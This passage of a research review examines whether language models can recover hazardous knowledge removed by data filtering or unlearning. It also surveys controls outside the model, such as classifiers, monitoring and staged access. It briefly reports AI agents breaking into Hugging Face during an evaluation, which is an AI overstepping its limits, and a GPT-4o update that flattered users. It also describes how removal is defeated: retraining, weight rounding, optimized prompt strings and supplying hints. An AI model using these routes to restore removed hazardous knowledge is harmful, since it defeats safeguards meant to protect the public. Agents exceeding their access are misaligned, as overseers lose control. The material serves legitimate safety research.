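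Models with a removable module are a less clean test of reconstruction than filtered models. In Roland and colleagues' method, flagged text sometimes updates the shared parameters as well as the module. This improves the module's performance but may leave traces of the text in the model after the module is removed. An answer from such a model could therefore come from those traces rather than from reconstruction.

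### Putting the knowledge back

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can train it further. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text on the removed subject, and found them more than ten times as resistant to this training as models with earlier safeguards added after training. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not raise the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid a safeguard that had only suppressed the knowledge, as one would expect if the knowledge was still in the weights.

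A reader of Roger's post suggested that cutting all knowledge of Harry Potter out of a trained model might leave a hole in the shape of Harry Potter. A little text about the books could then be enough for the model to recover what was cut, largely by drawing on its remaining knowledge. A model that had never read about Harry Potter should have no such hole, because its other knowledge would have formed without the books. The slow recovery of filtered models is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it, since *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) shows that differences in recovery speed can have causes other than missing information.

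Even slow recovery also takes little data compared with the original training. The 300 million tokens amount to less than 0.06% of the models' original training data. In Maiwald and colleagues' protein models, retraining on the removed data restored almost all of the lost performance with less than half a percent as many tokens as the original training. The computing needed rose with model size, so it might become a real obstacle to recovery in much larger models, but it was not one at the sizes they tested. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not much for anyone already able to retrain a model. They think collecting suitable text would be harder, and note that even the harmless stand-in material for WMDP cost over $200,000 to produce.

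Retraining of this kind and prompting both supply the missing knowledge from outside. To test prompting, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and put them to models with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary. They could still read a scientific passage and use it, as their developers intended.

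A second safeguard, added after training to disrupt internal activations on the removed subject, stopped the models from using the summaries. But no combination of safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues tried worked when they retrained a model and also gave it the summary.

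## The case for controls outside the model

Even if a model could never rebuild the knowledge its developer removed, users can paste documents containing it into prompts, and many models could find it by searching the web. People who hold this third view accept removal but argue that it can't be the only safeguard, and that something also has to check what goes into a model and what comes out.

### Why perfect removal is not enough

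Shumailov and colleagues set out the argument in July 2024. They consider a developer who wants to make a model unable to perform some task, and leave aside the use of unlearning for privacy. They count anything the model can draw on as knowledge, including its weights, the user's prompt and whatever a search tool can retrieve, but unlearning changes only the weights.

They then divide knowledge into axioms, which are the smallest units, and theorems, which are built from axioms. Their tiger example has six axioms (ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops) and three theorems:

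Cat = ear + eye + tail

Tiger = cat + big + striped

Zebra = big + striped + gallops

Unlearning "tiger" deletes the second line and leaves all six axioms in place, because "cat" and "zebra" still need them. A user who types the second line into the prompt gives the model the theorem back. This works because of in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a concept or task from the prompt alone. If M is the original model, M′ the model after removal and X a question about the removed material, the claim is that for a suitable prompt

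M′(prompt + X) ≈ M(X)

Shumailov and colleagues call this ununlearning, and their definition includes knowledge the model never had. Even exact unlearning therefore can't solve the problem, and they conclude that developers also have to filter queries and responses for as long as the model is in use.

They expect filters to be imperfect as well, because the same query can be harmless in one context and dangerous in another. Developers could also teach the model that a subject is off limits, but this requires foreseeing the harmful uses, and a user can learn from a refusal that the subject is dangerous.

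### Do models use what they are given?

Shumailov and colleagues offer a worked example but no experiment. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models answered questions well when the prompt contained the relevant summary, which supports the claim for models that never learned the material. Shumailov and colleagues also expect imperfect unlearning to make the problem worse, but there is evidence against this.

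In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) applied six unlearning methods to two small models that had learned facts about TOFU's invented authors. They then put the forgotten facts in the prompt and asked about them. On one model, Gemma-2B-IT, scores fell by 15.5% to 100% compared with the model before unlearning. RMU, which scrambles internal activations, left both models with scores below 0.05 out of 1. In one case, an RMU model repeated a meaningless syllable even though the answer was in the prompt. The least damaging method, which trains the model towards different answers instead of penalising the original ones, also removed the facts less thoroughly.

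Peng and colleagues regard this as a defect, because someone may want a company's model to forget their personal records but still help with those records when they supply them. The researchers therefore add a third term to the loss, which keeps the model's answers close to the original model's whenever the prompt contains the forgotten fact. With this term, RMU's scores rose to 0.99 on one model and 0.97 on the other, and across the methods tested, the facts stayed almost as well forgotten as before.

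A developer removing dangerous knowledge could leave out the third term and keep the damage as an extra barrier. But the barrier would be fragile, because retraining undid a similar safeguard that O'Brien and colleagues tried.

### Who can supply the missing knowledge

Resupply requires a person or a tool that has the information. Someone who already has complete instructions gains less from the model, though it could still explain them or help when something goes wrong. Developers worry particularly about people with less expertise. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes the danger as information that would help people with "basic technical backgrounds" develop weapons of mass destruction. A novice may not have the right document, or may not recognise it. If the model has no search tool either, ununlearning is little threat,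 and how well removal protects depends on whether the model can reconstruct the knowledge.

A search tool weakens this protection, because the model can look for the document on the novice's behalf. How well it would search is uncertain. Experts are better than other people at finding answers on the web in their own field. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) think the same may be true of language models, in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a review of safeguards for downloadable models. If so, a model that knows nothing about a subject would be bad at searching for information on it, and removal would still help. As of March 2026 they knew of no direct test. They suggest giving search tools to models with and without knowledge of a field and comparing them on complex, realistic tasks.

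### How much a user has to supply

A hint is partial resupply, and how large it has to be depends on what the model can work out. Let Y again be the removed knowledge and K everything the model retains. The uncertainty about Y that remains once K is known is written H(Y | K), and a hint Z settles the matter completely only if

I(Y; Z | K) = H(Y | K)

In other words, the user has to supply everything that K leaves open. Suppose the model has lost a map with 50 roads, and general knowledge leaves four equally likely lengths for each. That is 2 bits per road and 100 bits in all, and nobody can supply them without having the map. For Dijkstra's algorithm, H(Y | K) is zero because K already implies the algorithm. A hint then adds no information, but it can save the model a long search. "Use Prim's method, but count the distance from the starting town" is one line, and it contains the only correction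 that the analogy needs. (Zhao and colleagues tested hints on models that had lost Dijkstra's algorithm.)

The better a model is at reconstructing removed knowledge, the less a user has to supply, which weakens both removal and prompt filters. A filter has a chance of recognising a whole document pasted into a prompt, but a one-line hint may look innocent. Shumailov and colleagues ask who is responsible when one small, harmless piece of information leads to a harmful conclusion, and note that it is often hard to trace a model's behaviour back to what a particular user told it.

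An output filter that detects a dangerous answer works whether the model remembered the answer, found it in the prompt or worked it out, because the answer reads much the same in all three cases.

Removal can also make the other controls more effective. If a model lacks the knowledge, the user has to put it in the prompt or the model has to search for it, and the company running the model can see both. This benefit shrinks as models need less information from prompts and searches.

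### What developers report

Developers publish little about removing hazardous knowledge from their main models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which describes two downloadable models, is one of the clearest statements on the subject. OpenAI filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the models' training data, reusing filters it had built for GPT-4o, which it runs on its own computers.

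OpenAI's statements about newer models are more general. In its system card for a preview of GPT-5.6, OpenAI mentions classifiers that reduce harmful or sensitive content, such as sexual material, in the training data. In a summary of GPT-6 Astra's training data, prepared under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI describes the text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". Neither description makes clear whether the filters removed hazardous science.

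In an experiment that Anthropic published, Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models, one with and one without documents that a classifier had flagged as harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering out these documents reduced accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, which removed a third of the margin above chance, with no significant loss on tests of harmless tasks.

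The experiment also showed that it is hard to predict how well a filter will work. The classifier that did best on test documents needed too much compute to run on the whole dataset, so Chen and colleagues tried it as a second stage, after a classifier that needed less. The two-stage filter slightly increased the models' WMDP scores instead of reducing them, possibly because the test documents were written by a language model and differed from real training text. The researchers did not determine how much of the lost knowledge a prompt could restore. In its description of Claude Sonnet 5.5, a current model, Anthropic lists "deduplication and classification" among its filtering methods but gives no further detail.

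The companies describe controls outside the model more fully. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) announces two versions of one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic may have filtered the training data for both, but Fable's weights contain the same knowledge as Mythos's, so the two versions differ only in how access to that knowledge is controlled.

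According to the product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's safeguards send many flagged queries to less capable models. In most applications, Opus 4.8 answers flagged cybersecurity queries and Opus 5 answers flagged biology queries. By default, Anthropic also keeps users' data for 30 days to monitor for misuse.

These controls can block harmless requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which introduced the first such pair in June, acknowledges this, although the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two months later the company cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work in areas such as virology and toxicology. A developer can adjust a classifier like this after release, but restoring filtered knowledge requires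 more training.

OpenAI also combines several controls. It says it trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse harmful cybersecurity requests, added further protections against misuse, and uses monitoring that can stop activity that may be unauthorised. It planned to give the most advanced cybersecurity capabilities first to a group of testers, then to defenders through its Daybreak programme. The Next Web reports that access to Daybreak depends on identity checks, account security, monitoring, limits on use and legal declarations.

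Controls outside the model work only if someone turns them on. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident, which implies the agents were running without them.

Barez and colleagues argue that dual-use knowledge needs access controls that depend on context. Anthropic's two versions provide this by relaxing safeguards for approved users, and removable modules could provide it by taking the knowledge itself out of the public version. But Anthropic has not used such modules in any production model and isn't sure it ever will, according to its *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. The company also warns there that some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to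 separate them cleanly.

### Models that anyone can download

All these controls depend on the developer running the model and users reaching it over the internet. With an open-weight model, users download the weights and run them on their own machines. The developer can supply a filter, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use it. Nobody can monitor all the copies or check who is using them.

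The developer also can't withdraw the model. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and restored the previous version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, which according to Casper and colleagues had more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't add protections or revoke access after release, and that companies building on the model may have to recreate the safeguards in OpenAI's hosted products.

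Training a downloadable model to refuse offers little lasting protection. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines' explanation of its Inkling release, says this is because users can train the model further. Knowledge that the model lacks is also absent from every copy until someone puts it back. Downloadable models therefore depend more on removal than hosted ones do, but resupply is also hardest to control in them because no developer checks the prompts. Casper and colleagues know of no safeguard against resupply that also withstands tampering.

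Casper and colleagues also examined the documentation of popular downloadable language models that ten organisations released in 2025. Six reported filtering training data for safety, in descriptions that ranged from a sentence or two to a dedicated section. Some of these descriptions concerned later stages of training, when a model may already have learned the material. None mentioned training to resist tampering, and only OpenAI reported testing what its model could do after hostile retraining. The other developers may have taken precautions without reporting them. Filtering doesn't always work, and Casper and colleagues cite a study that found one version of it ineffective for gpt-oss.

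Developers justify releasing weights largely by testing how dangerous the model is without its safeguards. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and found that it stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model performed nearly as well. Thinking Machines trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and found them comparable to other open models. These comparisons become less reassuring as a developer's models near the frontier, and Thinking Machines says it will have to change its approach when its own models do.

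For more capable models, the company proposes to widen access in stages. It would first give a few users access through a hosted service, then give the public monitored access, and release the weights only if the evidence supported doing so. Users could also train a hosted copy on their own data, while the company monitored them and could cut off their access.

Thinking Machines is also interested in filtering, but it concedes that a capable model might rederive what filtering removed. If that happened, a hosted model would still have its outside controls, but a downloadable model would have lost the protection that filtering was supposed to build into its weights.

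## Is the knowledge gone, or only hidden?

When a model gives an answer that unlearning was meant to remove, the answer may have remained in the weights all along. Researchers have to rule this out before they can say that the model rebuilt the answer. Most of the evidence on this comes from relearning experiments, which train the model again after unlearning, often on material that neither contains nor implies the removed answers.

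### Retraining on some facts and testing the others

In their 2024 test with independent facts, Deeb and Roger made Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, unlearn sets of 785 facts. One set contained major twentieth-century events and their years. They then retrained the model on 628 facts from each set, called T, and measured its accuracy on the other 157, called V. If unlearning mainly taught the model not to answer such questions, retraining it to answer some of them should bring back the rest.

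The researchers unlearned the facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested the model with multiple-choice questions, so a method that suppressed only one format would gain nothing. They tried RMU, gradient ascent combined with training on retained material, and training on wrong answers. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on retained material fell by no more than 5%. Their measure of residue is

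recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining)

For knowledge from the model's ordinary training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, whether tested on the years, MMLU exam questions or a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. This rate slightly overstates recovery because it counts lucky guesses. If the original model scored 80% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 70%, or a little over four-fifths of the original margin above chance. Stronger unlearning made little difference. Even when RMU had damaged the model so much that it scored only 25% on retained material, the model still did well on the forgotten years after retraining.

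Deeb and Roger checked that retraining can expose selectively hidden facts by testing it on a model in which they had hidden some themselves. They first trained only the first half of the model's layers on the birth years of invented people, until it reached 98% accuracy. They then froze those layers, so the knowledge stayed in place, and trained the second half to suppress some of the years but not others. Accuracy fell to 35% on the suppressed years and was 82% on the others. Retraining on some of the suppressed years quickly raised accuracy on the rest of them to 83%.

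A low score after retraining is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone than a high score is that it was only hidden. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, because it is hard to divide a skill into parts that reveal nothing about one another.

The result was different for facts that the model had learned only recently. Deeb and Roger taught it random birth years for invented names in a short extra round of training, then applied the same test. RMU again left most of the information in the model, but the other two methods had recovery rates below 35%. That is close to complete removal, since a model that had never seen the birth years scored up to 31.2% after the same retraining. Deeb and Roger suspect that a short extra round of training makes only superficial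 changes, which are easy to reverse. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) similarly found that, in models that handle both images and text, knowledge from the original training faded more slowly under unlearning than knowledge added later.

Benchmarks such as TOFU, which train a model on invented facts and then remove them, may overstate how well unlearning works. Hazardous knowledge that a model picks up during ordinary training resembles the years of real events more than the invented birth years.

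### What brings the knowledge back

If the retraining material doesn't contain the answers, its subject may be what matters. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *BLUR*, found support for this. They made a model unlearn Harry Potter and then trained it further on one of three texts: paragraphs about Harry, general writing about wizards and magic, or Lorem ipsum, a meaningless filler text. They measured how much of the original model's answers reappeared, word for word and in the same order. After unlearning with NPO, the share was 0.28. Training on the paragraphs about Harry raised it to 0.49, and the writing about wizards raised it to 0.33, while the filler hardly changed it.

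*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) argues that this ordering came largely from how Hu and colleagues ran the comparison. The model trained on each text once, so longer texts produced more weight updates. BLUR also reports recovery only at the end of that pass, although recovery rises and falls during training. Yoon and colleagues gave every text the same number of training steps and took the best score at any step. Most of the advantage of related text disappeared, and for Harry Potter even the filler did about as well as the paragraphs about Harry.

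Taking the best score also favours whichever run fluctuates most, and more shared words may mean that the model has become fluent again without recovering many facts. But a model can't learn anything about Harry Potter from filler text, so any facts that returned after training on it must still have been in the weights.

Hu and colleagues had left TOFU out of their relearning tests because, with invented people, it was hard to grade how relevant a text was. Yoon and colleagues used TOFU to compare shared subject with shared wording. They made a model forget ten authors and then asked for each author's full name, given details such as the place and date of birth. Only the exact full name counted as a success. Before asking, they retrained the model on one of two sets of questions:

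- other questions about the same ten people, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born
- questions asking for the full names of different authors, in almost the same words as the test questions

To measure how alike two sentences are, they used

similarity(s₁, s₂) = 1 − d(s₁, s₂) / max(|s₁|, |s₂|)

where |s| is the number of characters in a sentence and d is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one sentence into the other. For example, "cat" becomes "cart" with one insertion, so their similarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The name questions about different authors had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions. The other questions about the same authors had an average of 0.23.

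With all three unlearning methods, training on name questions about different authors restored more of the forgotten names than training on questions about the people whose names were forgotten. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the name questions brought names back within a few training steps, while the questions about the same people brought back none. This is surprising because questions about the same people can contain the forgotten names. Those names can't be inferred from the names of other authors, so they must have been residue that unlearning left in the model. They came back even though the model had learned them in a short extra round of training, the condition in which unlearning tends to look most effective.

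Yoon and colleagues explain the result by separating the two parts of an answer. Most of it is standard wording, such as "The full name of the author is", and only the end contains the name. They compared how far unlearning raised the loss on each part:

loss ratio = L_wording / L_name

The ratio rose steadily during unlearning, so the model was mostly losing the standard wording rather than the name. Retraining on sentences with the same form restored the wording, and the name came back with it.

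If this explanation is right, varying the wording during unlearning should help. The researchers had GPT-4o rephrase the questions in the forget set, which lowered their similarity to the name questions about other authors from 0.45 to 0.22. The loss ratio then stayed near 1. After 50 steps of unlearning, retraining recovered none of the forgotten names, and the model's recall of the authors it was supposed to keep was also better than before.

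In the effect that Yoon and colleagues call syntactic similarity, knowledge returns after training on sentences with the same form. Analogy depends on relations between things, but the two are easy to confuse because both involve shared structure. Descriptions of Prim's and Dijkstra's algorithms, for example, can share almost all of their relations and few of their words. The two sets of name questions ask about the same relation, between a person's birth and name. Rephrasing the questions left that relation unchanged but stopped the names from returning, so the experiment is evidence of residue, not of analogical reasoning.

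### When knowledge returns slowly or not at all

Some recovery methods involve no retraining. Developers often round a model's weights to fewer digits to save memory. If unlearning has changed the weights by less than the rounding step, rounding can turn the unlearned model back into the original. Qian and colleagues tested six unlearning methods on general knowledge and on the Harry Potter books, in models of up to 32 billion parameters. They found that rounding, sampling several answers or repeating key words in the question could recover unlearned knowledge. Rounding adds no facts, so whatever it restores was already in the weights. Indirect questions also revealed facts that direct questions no longer did, although a model might answer some indirect questions by inference.

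Newer unlearning methods resist relearning better. In *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), researchers retrained unlearned models on a tenth of the forgotten material, then measured how easily the start of an answer brought out the rest. A comparison model that had seen none of the material before retraining scored low throughout. Knowledge removed with RMU came back strongly, but a model unlearned with a version of NPO that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole, rather than number by number, scored close to the comparison model. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that facts removed with JensUn++, another new method, did not resurface after further training on retained material.

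These results are encouraging, but slow relearning does not show that the knowledge is gone. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) studies small networks that learn an artificial grammar and then go through further training that leaves out some of its rules. The longer this further training lasted, the longer the networks took to relearn the missing rules. They took longer to relearn the simplest rules than an untrained network took to learn them, because they first had to undo the suppression caused by the further training.

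Deeb and Roger have a similar objection to using relearning speed as a measure. Nobody knows how many steps a model should need if the information is gone, and some methods are designed to make retraining harder. When they tested a model protected by one of these methods, retraining recovered as much information as it did in the original model.

### What shows up in the reasoning

A model's written reasoning, or trace, can contain knowledge that its answer leaves out. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, applied RMU to two reasoning models and tested them on WMDP. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the accuracy of the final answers fell from 61.8% to 30.7%, not far above guessing. Another language model, used to judge the traces, found sensitive content in 19.7% of them, down from 72.5% before unlearning. In the 14-billion-parameter model, that share fell from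 86.5% to 31.2%.

The figures don't show whether the model remembered the content in its traces or worked it out from other knowledge. The judge counted a trace if it supported the right answer, ruled out a wrong option, or added relevant facts or inferences. A model that had lost the answer could do some of this with general science. The judge in *CiPO* (2026) can't distinguish recall from reconstruction either, because it rates how far a trace "retains, reconstructs, or hints at" the forgotten knowledge.

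Invented facts largely avoid this problem, since a model can't infer them. In *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) taught a reasoning model a distinctive phrase about each of 60 fictional authors, then applied unlearning to its answers but not its reasoning. Given the first six tokens of a phrase, the model included the full phrase in 60% of its answers and 83% of its reasoning traces. The gap is not a reliable measure of how much the weights still hide, because the answers also depend on the trace. When the researchers replaced the trace with a short neutral sentence, without changing the weights, the share of answers with the full phrase dropped to 37%. In a second training run, the same replacement raised the share to 100%.

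Li, Fan and Zhuang conclude that the gap alone neither proves nor rules out hidden memory in the weights. Their result is stronger evidence against using the gap as a measure than against hidden memory itself. The prompt supplied only the start of each phrase, so a model that completed the phrase must have learned the rest in training.

Wang and colleagues also tried to remove the leaks with a method called R²MU, which scrambles the model's internal activations on the forgotten subject and on reasoning about it. The method also trains the model on mathematical reasoning to preserve that ability. The share of reasoning traces with sensitive content fell to about 1% in the smaller model and to zero in the larger one, and both models did nearly as well as before on a standard mathematics test.

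*REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) found that when R²MU was used to remove a model's knowledge of fictional authors, the model's reasoning broke down on 95% to 100% of questions about them. In one example, it repeated fragments of text and never reached an answer. The reasoning traces contained no forgotten facts largely because they were unreadable. With older methods, the reasoning stayed more coherent, but both the traces and the answers still leaked facts.

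Maccoby and Wang's own method, REDaCT, doesn't change the weights, so like other controls outside the model, it leaves all the knowledge in them. A small classifier reads the model's reasoning sentence by sentence. When it detects a fact the model is meant to forget, the system deletes the reasoning from that sentence onwards, inserts a learned signal that steers the model towards saying it doesn't know, and lets the model continue. On questions taken directly from the forget set, every final answer was a coherent refusal, and response time rose by only 5.9%. However, they tested REDaCT only on fictional authors.

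### Tests that teach the answer

A relearning experiment can also go wrong in the other direction, by supplying the knowledge it appears to recover. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. They used Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, so its original training could not have covered TOFU's authors. After they trained it on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about some of these authors, its accuracy on questions about the others rose significantly, although it had never been given any facts about them. The questions evidently share patterns that help with guessing. If someone removed all knowledge of these authors from a model and then ran a relearning test with such questions, the same rise in accuracy would look like leftover knowledge.

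The remedy is to give the same retraining to a model that never had the knowledge. Deeb and Roger did this for the invented birth years, and the comparison model stayed within about six points of chance. They had no such model for the years of real events, but patterns in the questions are unlikely to explain a recovery rate of 88%. Patterns are also unlikely to explain the results of Yoon and colleagues' name test, since a model can't guess an exact full name from other people's names.

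Prompts can carry information too. In one earlier test, researchers searched by computer for a string of 100 tokens that would make an unlearned model answer WMDP's biology questions when placed in front of them, and accuracy reached nearly 55%. Feng and colleagues estimate how much information that takes. Choosing among four options requires 2 bits, so the right answers to 55% of about 1,300 questions come to

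1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

The model's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so a string of 100 can hold

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

The string could in principle hold all the answers, but it is unclear whether it did, because the search used fewer than ten of the questions. Feng and colleagues also searched for a string on a model they had trained on the test questions. Giving that string to an ordinary model raised its accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as evidence that a string can inject knowledge, though part of the gain may have come from the ordinary model making better use of knowledge it already had.

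The test format also matters. With a string of this kind, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when graded on the letter it gave the highest probability, but only 26.3% when it had to write the answer out. Retraining showed a similar gap between choosing a letter and assigning probability to the answer's text, especially for models unlearned with NPO. A model that reliably picks the right letter has some information about the answer, unless the test supplied it, but someone who asks an open question may be unable to extract it.

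Feng and colleagues recommend that researchers add as little information as possible during a test and report how much they added. They also want tests to cover the ways people will really use a model. A poor test can miss residual knowledge as easily as it can give a false sign of it.

### When the facts do imply one another

Deeb and Roger's test needs independent facts, but the dispute about reconstruction concerns facts that are connected. If a model has forgotten that Anna is Clara's grandmother and the answer returns after further training, the model may have recovered the old fact or inferred it from what it knows about Ben. Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, separate the two by comparing the unlearned model with one retrained from scratch without the forgotten facts. They give both models the same further training, which contains none of those facts,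 and calculate

leakage = (rise in the unlearned model's score) − (rise in the retrained model's score)

The score measures how highly a model ranks the forgotten facts among the alternatives. Suppose it rises from 0.10 to 0.40 in the unlearned model and from 0.10 to 0.25 in the retrained one. The retrained model has no residue, so its 0.15 rise must come from inferring or otherwise generalising from other facts. The unlearned model's score rises by 0.30, and the extra 0.15 counts as leakage.

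Fazel and colleagues tested this on knowledge-graph embeddings, which are much simpler than language models. These represent each person, place or relation as a list of numbers, which is used to judge how likely a statement is to be true. In one experiment, an existing unlearning method pushed the forgotten facts almost as far down the ranking as retraining from scratch without them did. After both models were trained further on other true facts, the unlearned model regained more than the retrained one, and the difference was about as large as the drop the method had caused.

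A forgotten fact can partly return because it shares numbers with facts the model retains. Removing the fact that Anna is Ben's mother changes the numbers for Anna and Ben, which also makes the model worse at recognising Ben as Clara's father. Further training repairs that retained fact by moving Ben's numbers back, which also restores part of the forgotten fact. Fazel and colleagues designed a method that predicts this repair and avoids changes that the repair would undo. It reduced leakage by 46% to 82% compared with the best existing method for such models.

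Applying the comparison to a large language model would require a second model trained without the knowledge, for example on filtered data. The comparison also assumes that the unlearned model infers as well as the second model, which may not be true if unlearning has damaged its reasoning. Better unlearning can reduce only the leakage, because whatever the second model learns comes from the remaining facts and the further training.

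## Can a removed fact be inferred from the facts that remain?

A model that retains no trace of a fact may still be able to infer it from other facts. Researchers have much better measurements of deduction from facts that imply the missing one, and of induction from scattered hints, than of analogy.

### Deep unlearning

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, turned the deductive case into something measurable. Their example is a family about which a model knows three facts:

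- Camila's child is Wyatt (the target, k).
- Wyatt's father is Xavier (A).
- Camila's husband is Xavier (B).

The rule connecting them is that if X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then X's child is Y. In a real family, Camila could be Wyatt's stepmother, but the rule doesn't account for this.

Let K now stand for all the facts the model knew before unlearning, and R for the set of rules. The deductive closure, Ω(K, R), is the smallest set that contains K and everything the rules can derive from it, including what follows from facts already derived. If a method removes the facts in a set U, it has deeply unlearned the target when

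k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

where K \ U is what remains. A method that removes only k has unlearned it superficially, because A and B put k straight back into the closure.

Ideally, a method would remove no more than it has to. Wu and colleagues call a set of facts U* minimal if removing all of it puts the target out of reach but removing only part of it does not. The family has two minimal sets, {k, A} and {k, B}. The researchers then use two measures:

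Recall = the highest value, over all minimal sets U*, of |U ∩ U*| / |U*|

Accuracy = |(K \ U*) \ U| / |K \ U*|

The vertical bars count facts, and accuracy uses the minimal set that gave the highest recall. Suppose a method removes only k. It has removed one of the two facts in each minimal set, so its recall is 1/2. The only fact outside {k, A} is B, which the model still has, so its accuracy is 1. A method that removed all three facts would have a recall of 1 and an accuracy of 0.

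With a recall of 1/2, anyone who has A and B can still deduce the target. The target remains deducible at every recall below 1, because preventing its deduction requires removing a whole minimal set, which would make the recall 1. A high recall below 1 therefore shows that a method has removed many of the right facts but has left at least one way to deduce the target. According to Qian and colleagues, a later version of the benchmark adds a separate measure of success.

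Wu and colleagues invented a four-generation family network of 100 people, with 400 family relations, 300 biographical facts (birth years, birthplaces and jobs) and 48 rules. They trained four models on these facts, the largest being Llama 3 8B, and then tried to make each model forget 55 of the family relations, one at a time. Most of the relations and biographical facts were never targets, so the researchers could use them to measure how much other knowledge a method destroyed.

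The four unlearning methods were gradient ascent, NPO, task vector and *Who's Harry Potter*. Task vector trains a copy of the model on the target until the copy overfits, then changes the original weights in the opposite direction. *Who's Harry Potter* also uses an overfitted copy, but lowers the probability of the words that the copy favours.

None of the four methods reached 0.8 on both measures with any of the models. Gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B came closest, keeping 77% of the other facts when it forgot a single fact with a recall of at least 0.8. It could remove the target fact alone with little damage. Removing the supporting facts as well was harder, because deeply unlearning a single relation could mean removing more than ten facts.

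These results are from October 2024, and the models were small even then. The models had also learned the facts in a short extra round of training, and Deeb and Roger found that such facts are easier to remove than facts from ordinary training. On the other hand, the rules may make the task look harder than it is. Read literally, two of Wu and colleagues' rules count a son-in-law or daughter-in-law as a child, so a method may have had to remove facts that would not reveal the target in a real family.

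Wu and colleagues checked which facts each model still had, then applied the rules themselves instead of asking the model to deduce anything. So their test measures whether the premises remain in the model, but it doesn't show whether the model would combine them.

### Conclusions that are only likely

Few real facts follow from others by a strict rule. Removing the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano from a model may leave the facts that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. Meteorites form craters too, so these facts make it likely, but not certain, that Mount Fuji is a volcano. *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, which gives this example, measures how strongly the remaining facts support a removed one.

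The researchers took 200 facts for each of two models from a knowledge base built largely on Wikipedia. After unlearning, they asked the model about related facts within three steps of the target, and kept those it confirmed with enough confidence. They gave these facts to a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, which rated from 0 to 5 how well they supported the target. For each target they calculated

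effectiveness = (rating before unlearning − rating after) / (rating before unlearning)

and took the average. They also calculated it in the usual way, from the model's confidence in the target fact alone.

Including the related facts lowered the effectiveness of unlearning by at least 20% in most cases, and by more than 30% in over half. Many of the methods had achieved little to begin with, so some large percentage drops were small in absolute terms. One score fell by 74%, from 0.027 to 0.007. Where unlearning had worked better, the percentage drop was often smaller. The score for one version of NPO fell by 15%, from 0.690 to 0.585.

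The stronger model did all the reasoning, under instructions to use only the facts it received. The researchers inspected 50 of its answers and found that it had followed these instructions. Its ratings were also close to those of three doctoral students. The experiment therefore shows what a capable person or program could work out by questioning the unlearned model, but not that the unlearned model would reach the same conclusion unaided.

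### Six forms of question

Qian and colleagues did question the unlearned models themselves. Their August 2026 benchmark puts questions in six logical forms to three models, each treated with the same six unlearning methods as in their recovery tests. Their main measure is

forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning) / (accuracy before unlearning)

which they report as a percentage. At 0, unlearning has changed nothing, and at 100, the model no longer gets any of the questions right. A negative value means that its accuracy has gone up.

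The scores below are for three of the methods on the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B. Attention shifting, the one not yet described, trains a model to attend less to important words in the forget set.

| What the question requires | Task vector | RMU | Attention shifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling the fact directly | 59.0 | 22.0 | 5.8 |
| Following a chain (A leads to B, B leads to C) | 63.5 | 33.0 | −16.3 |
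| Applying a general rule to one case | 52.7 | 6.8 | −54.8 |
| Reasoning from a negated consequence (if A then B; not B; so not A) | 27.6 | 10.6 | −43.9 |
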